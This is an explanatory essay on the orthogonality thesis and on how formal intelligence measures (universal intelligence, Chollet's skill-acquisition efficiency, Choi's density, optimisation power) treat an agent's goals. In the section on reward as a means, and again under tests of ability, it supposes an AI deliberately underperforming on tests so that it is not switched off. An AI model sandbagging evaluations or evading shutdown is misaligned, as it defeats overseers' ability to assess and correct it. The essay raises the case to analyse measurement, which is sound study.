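# Can a superintelligence's goals be more or less intelligent? What measures of intelligence say about goals

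## What it would mean to call a goal unintelligent

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine far more intelligent than any human could have a goal that most people would call stupid. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Some say that such a machine is close to a contradiction, because anything clever enough to outwit humanity would be too clever to use its power to make paperclips. Others think such a machine is possible. They define intelligence as skill at getting what one wants, and they think a machine could have any amount of that skill while wanting something that people find pointless or horrible.

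In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). The definition leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. The dispute is over whether it settles anything about the system's goals.

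### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a program. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues to help achieve another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Orthogonality*, a page of their *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. One person learns carpentry because they need a table, and their neighbour learns it because they enjoy it. If somebody gives the first person a table, they lose their reason for learning, and it would be a bit foolish to carry on. A free table wouldn't change the neighbour's reason for learning.

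Researchers often write an agent's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An agent that cannot be sure what its actions will lead to can then compare them by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a paperclip maximiser assigns one unit of utility to each paperclip. One plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain. Another has a one-in-five chance of yielding 10,000 and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected utility is 2,000, and the agent chooses it. A staple maximiser would make the same calculation, counting staples instead of paperclips.

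A more intelligent agent can improve this process by estimating probabilities more accurately and by thinking of plans that a less intelligent agent would miss. The utility function is an input to the sum, and calculating the sum doesn't involve judging whether that function is sensible. Müller and Cannon stress that the case for separating intelligence from goals relies on this feature, because it assumes that somebody gives the system its objective and that the objective stays the same however good the system becomes at reaching it.

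### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the separation of intelligence from goals its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, where each point represents a possible agent. His examples include a machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that only wants to calculate digits of pi forever. He admits a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

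Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, that is, working out which actions lead to a given result. He distinguishes this from rationality, because some philosophers use that word for something more demanding, which includes having reasonable basic preferences. He takes no stand on whether there are objective moral facts that a fully rational agent would grasp and feel moved by. Even if there are, he argues, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He uses the narrow sense of intelligence because anyone who wants to forecast what a system will do needs to know how well it plans, and a system that fails every test of wisdom might still be very powerful.

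Part of the thesis follows directly from this definition, since a measure of planning skill that ignores what the plans are for cannot rank goals. (Other definitions, including the "general intelligence" that Müller and Cannon discuss, count reflection on goals as part of intelligence.) The substantial part is the claim that becoming a better planner does not force particular goals on an agent in some other way. Bostrom takes some support for this claim from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But he does not rest the thesis on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

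Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, splits the claim into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is about existence. Making paperclips is a problem that a mind can work on, so somewhere among all possible designs there is an agent that works on it because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings. The only difficulty in its thinking is the difficulty already present in the question of which policies lead to many paperclips. (A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it may meet.)

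Yudkowsky supposes that aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a given policy yields and searching for a policy with a high number. They would still eat, since starving people make few paperclips, and the dullness of paperclips would not make the calculation harder. If the same prediction and search were connected directly to action, without any payment, the result would be an agent that makes paperclips because it wants them. It could be at least as good at the job as the bribed people. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of this argument in which a person has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family and doesn't quit on noticing that the cubes are boring.

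The doubtful step is the rewiring, because the bribed person has a further reason to care about paperclips and the rewired agent has none. Yudkowsky recognizes this and says what would refute him. An agent might be able to keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if a defect in its self-reflection kept it from noticing how pointless they are. A bribed superintelligence without that defect would then outperform it, and the strong form would be false. He would also count it against the thesis if an agent had special difficulty working out how to make sure it keeps pursuing its goal. So he treats the strong form as a claim about how minds work that could turn out to be wrong, rather than one that is true by definition.

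Some goals are impossible to advance, however intelligent the agent is. Yudkowsky's examples include making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once, and making a certain cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical digest) of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible. The first goal contradicts itself, and nobody could compute how to bring about the second. If "unintelligent goal" meant a goal that skill cannot advance, these would qualify, but making paperclips would not.

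### Possibility and likelihood

Bostrom explains in a footnote that "could in principle" means almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but giving a superintelligence the goal one has in mind may not be easy in practice. Yudkowsky likewise says he means "at least one possible agent" in the whole space of designs, and he notes that some designs cannot take some goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the world.

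One of Yudkowsky's supporting arguments shows how little an existence claim implies. A million bits could describe 2^1,000,000 minds, so the statement "some mind has property P" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and "no mind has property P" has as many chances to be false. Yudkowsky concedes that this works for any property. The argument also doesn't establish how common such minds are. The weak form would be true whether the space contained a single brilliant paperclip maximiser or consisted mostly of them. Even a known frequency would be a poor forecast of what engineers will build, because they do not draw minds at random.

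Several critics accept that a superintelligence could have a crude goal but dispute how likely that is. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a paperclip AI that has mastered human moral philosophy to deceive people better, but never uses it to question its own directive. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, likewise concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser exists among possible minds, but disputes that realistic training and competition would tend to produce one. It adds that the paperclip example illustrates that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but also introduces, without argument, the assumption that a crude goal would stay fixed while the agent reflected on everything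 else.

That is a fair criticism of how people sometimes use the example, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's thesis. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung likewise argues that the orthogonality thesis would still be strictly true even if moral learning were so tied to other learning that a superintelligence would very likely turn out good. Bostrom does discuss likelihood elsewhere in his paper, where he says that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. That may be right, but it is a separate claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support.

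Under the thesis, we can't infer from a system's extreme intelligence alone whether its goals are good or bad, since Yudkowsky's space of designs contains both kind machines and paperclip maximisers.

### Four complaints

People who call a goal stupid could mean at least four different things. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote, in an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, that "a goal itself is neither intelligent or unintelligent". Yet in a passage that ArtsJournal reposted under the title *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a machine that pursued nothing but paperclips "artificially stupid". Both remarks can be true, but only if the stupidity lies somewhere other than in the goal itself.

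Calling a goal unintelligent could mean that it is a poor means to something else the agent wants. In Pinker's example, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. A company's AI that kept making paperclips after the last customer had gone would be stupid in this way if it wanted profit. Both sides agree that intelligence tends to correct such mistakes. But this criticism doesn't apply to a final goal, because the agent doesn't pursue it as a means to anything else.

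A goal may also conflict with the agent's other goals. Pinker seems to have this in mind in the paperclip passage, where the machine pursues one goal while "oblivious to every other goal", such as not turning people into paperclips. Whether the machine is being unintelligent depends on whose goals those are. If the machine itself wants people to live, killing them for their atoms is a mistake by its own standards, and a more intelligent machine would avoid it. If only its makers want people to live, the mistake is theirs, not the machine's. Pinker adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. This is again a claim about likelihood, and it concerns the makers' good sense.

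Someone who calls a goal unintelligent may instead be predicting that a very intelligent agent could not keep it. One can believe this without thinking that paperclips are worthless. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that competition will favour systems that value intelligence itself over systems that must preserve the concept of a paperclip whenever they revise their understanding of physics. It does not expect the winners to be kind to humans. Yudkowsky describes, but rejects, a more hopeful version in which the AI reflects on paperclips, finds them stupid and adopts the good of all sapient life as its goal. Either version, if true, would threaten the strong form of orthogonality, which says that wanting paperclips creates no extra difficulty for an intelligent agent. The weak form would survive if even one very intelligent agent could keep such a goal.

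Finally, someone may mean that the goal is not worth pursuing, whoever pursues it and however well. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* mainly argues that some goals are unintelligent in this sense. It claims that an agent vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. The argument depends on moral realism, the view that moral claims state facts about the world, which the essay considers about 85% likely. After considering objections, the author still has a credence near 50% in the orthogonality thesis, so the essay gives reasons to doubt the thesis more than it refutes it.

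The argument also requires the agent both to see that paperclips are worthless and to care that they are. Dung allows that a superintelligence might give the best available answers about what it ought to do, and write first-rate ethics papers, without having any motive to act on them. A person can therefore think that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless and that a superintelligence could still want one. Yudkowsky holds that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that paperclips are good or that sapient life is bad.

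### Five test agents

How far these complaints bear on intelligence depends on how we measure it. The five imagined agents below help compare measures. They are equally good at prediction and planning, and differ only in what they want.

- A paperclip maximiser. Its utility function is the number of paperclips that ever exist.
- A staple maximiser, which is the same machine with staples in place of paperclips. If a measure gives these two different scores, the difference might come from the goals themselves or from something incidental, such as how much steel each product takes.
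- An agent that wants to cease existing at once. It has no further aims, so it has no use for money, knowledge or allies beyond what it needs in order to stop.
- An agent with circular preferences. It prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Each of these preferences is perfectly ordinary when taken singly.
- An agent that is indifferent to its own suffering on future Tuesdays. It comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When a Tuesday arrives, the agent minds pain as much as anyone. When it plans ahead, Tuesdays do not count, so it will book an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on the Wednesday. It has no false beliefs about how the operation will feel. Bostrom is willing to leave open whether this agent is irrational, so long as one grants that it need not be unintelligent. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously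 true* takes the same agent as evidence for the opposite side, on the grounds that a fully rational mind would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

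## Scoring an agent by rewards it is given

One way to compare the five test agents is to give each of them a huge number of tasks, reward success on a common scale, and add up each agent's rewards. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed this idea as an equation. They started from definitions of intelligence proposed by psychologists and other experts, and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

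To measure that ability, a tester has to tell the agent the goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would only work for agents that understand language. Legg and Hutter borrow a solution from animal trainers. The environment sends the agent a number, the reward, that indicates how good its current situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter admit that this in a sense fixes the agent's goal, but they don't find it very limiting, because an environment can reward almost anything, such as winning a game, solving a puzzle or guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

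### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter call their measure universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and μ is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

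The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next, but the examiner would mark 58 wrong. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor, but that dispute is about which tasks should count most, and the goal in all of them is still reward.

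To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits (real programs would be much longer), so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In the first, one button gives a reward and another gives a penalty. The second rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons. In the third, the agent must climb a slide, which earns nothing, before it can get a reward for sliding down. The total reward in each environment can range from −1 to 1. An agent that seeks reward works out each environment, loses a little while learning, and averages 0.8 in each. An agent that avoids reward works them out equally well and averages −0.8. A third agent acts without regard to reward, and its gains and losses cancel.

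| Agent | Button game (weight 1/2) | Alternation game (weight 1/4) | Slide game (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Reward avoider | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.7 |
| Reward ignorer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing rewards over many environments limits how much narrow skill or luck can raise an agent's score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn nearly all the reward available in the chess environment but very little elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter give it a very low score. They also describe a game in which a stranger points at twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?" and hands over the note after each yes. A sensible player will have learned to say yes every time by the thirteenth note, when the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and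 survive, but few other environments would reward failing to spot a pattern.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the same weights as in the formula. It revises these beliefs as observations come in, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody could build AIXI or compute universal intelligence exactly. AIXI still shows that, on this definition, the perfectly intelligent agent is one that wants reward.

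Some researchers doubt that wanting reward can substitute for having goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports the objection by Vamplew and colleagues that much intelligent human behaviour doesn't fit the pursuit of any single number.

### Negative intelligence

Legg and Hutter limited rewards to between 0 and 1, so no agent could score below zero. The negative score in the example comes from *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, in which Alexander and Hutter (2021) extended the measure to environments that can also punish agents. They argue that an agent's intelligence can then be negative, because if the measure represents the ability to extract large rewards on average, an agent that reliably extracts large punishments should score below zero.

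Their main result concerns pairs of agents. Every agent has a dual, which behaves exactly as the original would if every reward it saw had the opposite sign. Whatever ingenuity the original puts into earning rewards, its dual puts into earning punishments. Every environment has a dual as well, which punishes where the original rewards. An agent's dual, placed in an environment's dual, earns exactly minus what the agent earns in the original environment. Alexander and Hutter use this to prove that

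Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

as long as each environment carries the same weight as its dual. Whether it does depends on the reference machine, the universal computer whose programs we measure when we calculate K. The theorem needs a symmetric machine, one on which every environment and its dual have equally short programs. Given a suitable way of encoding histories, Alexander and Hutter can convert any universal machine into a symmetric one by making every program begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that tells the machine whether to flip the rewards. The theorem also leaves out environments where some agent's expected total reward doesn't exist or falls outside the range from −1 to 1.

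Without symmetry, the result can fail. On some machines, the shortest program describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and this environment can outweigh all the others and make every agent's score positive.

So any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0 on a symmetric machine. Flipping the rewards doesn't change what such an agent does, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. An agent that presses the same button forever will do well in some environments, but equally badly in their duals. Ignoring rewards here means that the agent's actions don't depend on past rewards at all, even as evidence. A paperclip maximiser that noticed its reward going up whenever a delivery of wire arrived would probably use the reward as a clue, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

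So the formula does rank goals. The reward seeker and its dual are the same machine apart from a sign, and they are equally good at prediction and planning, so the 1.4-point gap between them in the example comes entirely from their goals. But the gap exists only because the people who designed the measure decided beforehand that agents should seek reward. Alexander and Hutter imagine a parallel universe where researchers adopted the opposite convention and counted punishments as success, and they consider its theory no less valid than ours. The reward avoider would score 0.7 there. Because the ranking reverses when the convention changes, it can't support the view that paperclips are a stupid goal.

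Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score, which would give the seeker and the avoider 0.7 each. They compare the avoider to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test. On a test of twenty questions, a guesser would do this about once in a million attempts, so it takes as much knowledge as a perfect score, and we might assume that the person meant to do it. They say this version would be closer to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and they treat both versions as valid measures of different things. But the absolute value credits only one more goal, avoiding reward. An agent that is indifferent to reward still scores 0, so a machine that could cover a continent with paperclip factories would score the same as one that only ever presses the same button.

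### Reward as a means to something else

That tie depends on the paperclip maximiser ignoring reward, and a capable one often wouldn't. Yudkowsky's bribed people make paperclips for money they want for other purposes, and a paperclip maximiser can take a bribe too. Suppose a company runs the three games and promises to put the highest scorer in charge of a steel mill. The paperclip maximiser would then learn the games as carefully as the reward seeker, average 0.8 in each, and score 0.7. The formula can't distinguish the two agents, because π specifies only what an agent does in each situation and no other term represents why.

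An agent could also have a reason to score badly. If the company planned to switch off anything that looked too clever, the paperclip maximiser would do best to play at a mediocre level. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill but not of a final goal, and a low score might come from inability, indifference or caution.

This also means that the descriptions of the test agents don't determine their scores. An agent that plans superbly and wants paperclips may or may not try to win a coin-guessing game, depending on what it thinks the winnings are good for. If its world contains only the game, with no wire to make paperclips from and nothing to spend the winnings on, no guess leads to more paperclips than any other, so its goal gives it no reason to play well.

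Legg and Hutter write that an agent might have no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence in a way that affects its surroundings. In that case, they say, its intelligence would be "unobservable" and "of no practical consequence". That may be true of an agent that does nothing, but not of a paperclip maximiser at work in a steel mill, which pursues its objective energetically. A tester who looked only at reward would miss the maximiser's intelligence, even though it would have consequences for everyone nearby and anyone watching the mill could observe it.

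They also concede that reward doesn't strictly belong in the environment. The universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and when a person touches something hot, their own body interprets the event as bad. A more accurate framework, they say, would add a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and issues rewards accordingly. They include this system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple. If each agent had its own goal system instead, the test would measure how well agents achieve their own goals, and the paperclip maximiser would no longer need an incentive to pursue rewards set by someone else.

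### The choice of reference machine

Even if everyone agreed that reward should be the goal, agents' scores would still depend on the reference machine, which sets the language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, for example, the program for the chess environment is very short. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. But Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that people stuck to simple reference machines.

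Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. They use rewards from 0 to 1. If AIXI, with its beliefs set by some ordinary reference machine, starts by going left, we can construct an environment where going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell") and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever ("heaven"). We can then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Measured on the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999. AIXI itself hasn't changed, and it made no mistake in its reasoning, because the trap was improbable under its own weights.

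Leike and Hutter can also use this trick to bring any policy that a computer can carry out as close as they like to the top score. They write an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it no further reward once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine that puts enough weight on that environment. "Do nothing" is such a policy, so on some reference machines an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score.

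They get an equally strange result by building the same threat into AIXI's own beliefs. AIXI then follows the favoured policy to avoid hell, unless it expects to earn almost nothing by doing so. If the policy correctly predicts only every third digit in a string of zeros and ones, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get half right.

One objection is that nobody would choose machines like these. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural and hope that the results will guide the search for natural ones, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the mathematics had no solution. Another idea is to admit only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but the result then depends on which standard is chosen. Requiring short translators wouldn't give much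 protection against rigged machines anyway. To make AIXI obey a policy whenever it expects more than 0.001 in reward from doing so, Leike and Hutter need a rigged machine that can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most ten extra bits. A translator in the other direction must include, among other things, a description of the favoured policy, which can be short too, as it is for "do nothing".

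Dropping the weights doesn't help. Without them, we could call one agent better than another only if it earns at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is worse than another by this standard, because for any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the opposite.

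The symmetry condition prevents some of the abuse. The trap that sends AIXI to hell for going left would have a dual, with the same weight, that sends it to heaven for going left, and their effects on its score would cancel. A tester could still choose which kinds of task count most. Alexander and Hutter suggest this might be an advantage, since a machine on which chess environments have short programs would give a measure of chess intelligence.

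I think it is fair to call universal intelligence a family of measures, one for each reference machine. They all take reward as the goal, but they differ in which ways of earning it matter.

### Tests of ability assume effort

People who test real systems mostly give them problems to solve. Scores on these tests still depend on the test-taker's goals, even though the tests don't define intelligence as the pursuit of reward. A score reflects ability only if the test-taker tries to solve the problems. Legg and Hutter mention a related difficulty with animals. An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat and has to guide it with food, so learning what the task is gets mixed up with solving it. And a rat that isn't hungry may stay where it is even if it knows the way through the maze.

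In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet separates intelligence from skill, because a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can become highly skilled at a task without being able to handle anything new. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level on a new kind of puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent.

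Measuring how much skill a system has acquired involves assuming that it is trying. Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence, and the tester sees only the output. An agent that grasps the rule after ten examples but doesn't bother to use it until the ten-thousandth looks exactly like a slow learner. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but not for how much the agent wants to solve puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that the skill-acquisition definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is all that intelligence requires. It finds that definitions based on human psychological tests don't specify this either.

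The best-known recent definition of that kind is in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Hendrycks and others, which describes artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into separate components. Psychologists have built many tests to isolate these components in people, and Hendrycks and his co-authors used this approach to score the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5.

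A person taking such a test usually has some reason to do their best, and an examiner can often tell when they don't. Neither is guaranteed with a machine. Legg and Hutter warned that human tests make assumptions that computers may violate, such as that the test-taker isn't just a bundle of programs for answering IQ questions. The tests also assume that the test-taker is trying. Answering everything wrong on a true-false test shows that the test-taker knows the answers, but it could instead get half of them right on purpose and score the same as a guesser. Taking the absolute value of the score wouldn't reveal that it was holding back.

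One recent proposal does without goals altogether. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence density as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system S can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of its complete description in bits. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. Take multiplication. A table of all products of single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, which gives it a density of about 0.01. Adding the rules for carrying brings the description to about 800 bits, but the system can now multiply numbers of any length. For numbers with n digits its density is about 6.6n/800, or 0.8 when n is 100 and 8 when n is 1,000. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its outputs keep multiplying in this way while its description stays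 the same length. A lookup table, which needs a new entry for every new answer, only memorises.

The formula doesn't include reward, and Choi says explicitly that correctness plays no part in it. On this view, a system that generalises without limit and gets everything wrong is poorly calibrated but not unintelligent. The reward seeker and the reward avoider therefore score equally, since turning one into the other takes only a change of sign, which hardly affects the length of the description.

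Goals still affect the measure in two ways. One is through C, which covers everything that contributes to the system's output, presumably including its goal. If a full description of human values took a billion bits and "paperclips" took a few thousand, the machine with human values would have the lower density for the same range of outputs. That is an odd reason to call it less intelligent. Choi, however, emphasizes how density grows more than its value at any one point, and a longer goal wouldn't affect that growth.

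An agent's goal can also affect its score through N. An agent whose goal calls for the same response to every input produces only one output, which is the reason Choi gives a rock a density of about zero. If N instead counted what an agent could do if it wanted to, someone would have to find that out. In practice, Choi would have an interrogator check that the system's outputs follow from their context, that answers to unrelated questions don't predict one another, and that the system stops when it should. Passing these checks is enough to show intelligence, but an agent that chose to answer every question with silence would fail them whatever it was capable of. Measuring intelligence from outside therefore still requires assuming that the agent is trying.

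### What the test agents score

The agent that wants to cease existing leaves as soon as it can, so it gives up any later rewards. This usually lowers its score, but not always. Alexander and Hutter point out that anyone should walk away from a slot machine that only takes money, and in an environment like that, this agent does as well as the best reward seeker.

The agent with circular preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa can score as high as any other agent if it wants reward and no environment rewards it based on which drink it picks.

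The agent that is indifferent to its own suffering on future Tuesdays does lose points if we count pain as negative reward. If the operation on Tuesday gives a reward of -0.5 and the pinprick on Wednesday gives -0.01, an agent that chooses the operation gets 0.49 less reward than it could have. Universal intelligence adds up rewards regardless of the day of the week, so this choice lowers the agent's score. But this reflects the same built-in preference as before, because the formula includes Tuesdays only because its designers wanted total reward, and the agent wants something slightly different.

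The scores of the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser depend on how the test is set up. If both ignore reward, they both score 0 on any symmetric reference machine, however much weight that machine gives to tasks involving stationery. If both can use their winnings to buy steel, they both score 0.7 in the three games. If the prize is a paperclip factory that can't be converted to make anything else, the paperclip maximiser scores 0.7 and the staple maximiser, which has no use for it, may score 0. On a lopsided machine that gives most of its weight to environments that reward making paperclips, the paperclip maximiser scores higher even if it doesn't care about reward. Tests of ability would separate the two only if one had more reason to try, and Choi's density would separate them only by the few bits it takes to write "paperclip" instead of "staple". Each of these differences comes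 from the prize, the weights or the wording, and a tester could reverse it by swapping paperclips for staples in the set-up.

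## Scoring an agent by its own goal

In the reward tests, a paperclip maximiser that ignored reward scored 0 on any symmetric machine, however many paperclips it could make. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a measure that avoids this problem by using the agent's own ranking of outcomes. He called it optimisation power and described it in two blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*.

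To calculate it, we list all the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. We count the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it brought about, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random pick from the list would have suited the agent just as well. Yudkowsky then takes the logarithm to base 2 and drops the minus sign, which gives a number of bits:

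OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as x / all outcomes)

Each extra bit means the agent hit a target half the size. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

Suppose a steel mill could end the year in any of 1,024 states, and no two states have the same number of paperclips or the same number of staples.

| Result in the agent's own ranking | Outcomes at least as good | Share | Bits |
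|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/512 | 9 |
| 32nd | 32 | 1/32 | 5 |
| 512th | 512 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

A paperclip maximiser scores 10 bits if it gets the mill into the state with the most paperclips, and a staple maximiser scores 10 bits if it gets an identical mill into the state with the most staples. An agent that wants as few paperclips as possible ranks the states in the opposite order from the paperclip maximiser, and it also scores 10 bits if the mill ends up with the fewest. The formula only uses the number of outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one achieved, so an agent can't lose points for having a pointless or cruel goal.

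A goal can still limit an agent's score. Suppose an agent only wants the number of paperclips to be even, and half of the 1,024 states satisfy it. Whenever it succeeds, half the outcomes are just as good, so it can never score more than 1 bit. An agent that doesn't care what happens always scores 0. If the agent that wants to cease existing wants nothing else, and does so at once in 64 of the states, it can score at most 4 bits, because its goal is easier to satisfy completely than a more specific one. The limit depends on how finely a goal distinguishes between outcomes, which has little to do with whether the goal is worth having.

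### Luck, resources and the list of outcomes

Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one scores about 20 bits for buying a ticket. To deal with luck, Yudkowsky suggests rating plans instead of results, by counting how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. This requires a utility function, because a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to decide whether a small chance of the best outcome is worth the risk of the worst. It also requires probabilities, which the tester has to supply, so a tester with worse information than the agent may underrate a good plan. Yudkowsky says the main sign of this would be that the agent's plans consistently turn out better than the tester expected.

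Optimisation power also ignores the resources an agent uses. Readers of the two posts pointed out that the best method, by this measure, is usually to try every option and keep the best one. Yudkowsky addresses this by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, so that intelligence means efficient optimisation. On this view, evolution is stupid by human standards because it needed millions of species and vast amounts of time, even though engineers can't yet build a butterfly. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain in the posts how to add up an hour of thought and a tonne of steel, and two testers who weighted them differently could disagree about which of two agents was more intelligent.

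A related objection is that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely things. One reader said that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he might at best make a wooden bicycle, even though his skill would be the same in both places. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with the number of bits an agent achieves in a single domain. His full definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to do well at many kinds of problem. By this definition, an agent that owned one extremely good paperclip factory and was helpless outside it would not be very intelligent.

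The list of outcomes is harder to fix. Say the paperclip maximiser has achieved the best of the 1,024 states, which gives it a score of 10 bits. The tester can change that score by changing the list, even though the agent does the same thing. If the tester adds 1,047,552 different ways for the mill to end up in ruins, the list grows to 1,048,576 outcomes and the score rises to 20 bits. If the tester instead divides the best state into 1,024 versions that differ only in the colour of the walls, 1,024 of the 2,047 outcomes are tied for best and the score falls to about 1 bit.

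Yudkowsky allows outcomes to have different weights. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives these weights a natural interpretation as a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The ruined mills then hardly matter if a mill left alone rarely falls into ruin. Dividing a state by wall colour doesn't matter either, because the versions' probabilities add up to that of the original state.

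With a default, though, the score depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the mill, left alone, has a 50% chance of reaching the best state for paperclips. The paperclip maximiser then gets 1 bit for reaching it, while a staple maximiser could get many more by converting the mill to make staples. If the mill had started out making staples, the scores would be reversed.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

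To calculate an agent's optimisation power, we have to know its goal. The test agents' descriptions include their goals. With an animal or an unfamiliar program, a tester would have to infer the goal from behaviour, and could easily do so in a way that makes any system look highly intelligent.

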